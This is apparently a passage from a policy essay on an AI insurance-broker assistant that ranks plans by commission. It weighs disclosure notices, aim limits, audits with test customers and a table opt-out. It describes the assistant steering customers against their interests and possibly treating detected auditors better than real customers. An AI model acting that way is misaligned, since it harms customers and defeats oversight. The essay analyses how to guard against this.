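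Suppose 1,000 customers see the list, of whom 700 have no medical bills and 300 have bills above €3,000. If listing Plan A first moves a tenth of each group from Plan B to Plan A, 70 people save €1,200 each and 30 people lose €1,300 each. If the notice doesn't change what customers choose, the 30 still lose a total of €39,000, even though the broker has been completely open.

Limits on aims could protect people who never read a notice. For example, a law could forbid brokers from ranking plans by commission. But that might not help the 30, because a broker could get the same list by ranking plans by monthly premium. A better rule would make the broker ask about expected medical bills and rank plans by total cost. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as a good ranking, which is difficult when plans also differ in their doctors or hospitals.

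Such a rule would also need outside audits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the company chooses to report, and they argue for making disclosures "binding and auditable". Auditors could send in test customers who differed only in their medical needs, then compare the order and wording across thousands of conversations. This would reveal patterns no real customer could see. The broker might recognise the test customers and treat them better, so auditors would probably also need records of real conversations, with safeguards for medical details.

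Another option is to give customers an easy way to switch the steering off. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that a user could add to counter sponsored recommendations. Across ten open models, the most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, and in two OpenAI models it cut the rate to zero. The broker could offer a button that shows both plans in a table with their total costs at several levels of medical bills.

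A customer will type such a request only if she already suspects something, and even a visible button is only an opt-out. Many people would not press it, for the same reasons they keep other defaults. The assistant could instead show everyone the table first and give its recommendation on request. That would reduce unwanted steering, but some customers came to the assistant because they did not want to study a table.

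### The case for open steering

Someone who accepts the publicity condition might object that these proposals treat a success as a failure. If the broker explains the list and customers still choose Plan A, the steering still works after it is disclosed, which is what Kant's test requires of a policy. Customers may also have taken the order as advice. A person who asks for help choosing insurance wants the answer to influence her, so it would be strange to judge a recommendation by how completely a warning cancels its influence.

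The figures in the example give this objection some force. The 70 people who benefit save €84,000 in total, more than twice what the others lose, and a warning strong enough to stop the steering would cost them that money. Disclosure may also affect people who don't need protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their warning worked differently on people who already supported the chatbot's position and people who did not. They also see chatbots as a promising way for governments to inform the public, and worry that disclosure could damage the reputation of institutions that use them.

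The objection is convincing when the steering is open, people understand it and it leads to an outcome they want. But the broker cannot show that customers want Plan A by observing that they stay with it. The tenants in Steffel and colleagues' study kept to defaults whose influence they apparently did not know how to correct for. The gain to the 70 also does not justify the loss to the 30 when the broker could avoid that loss by asking one more question.

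So the broker should first ask each customer whether she wants the lowest monthly price or the lowest likely total cost, and what medical bills she expects. If it then ranks the plans by her answers and explains the ranking, it is not a concern that the recommendation influences her choice. If a customer with large bills asks for the lowest total cost and still gets Plan A first because of the commission, the advice is bad even if a clear notice honestly explains the ranking.
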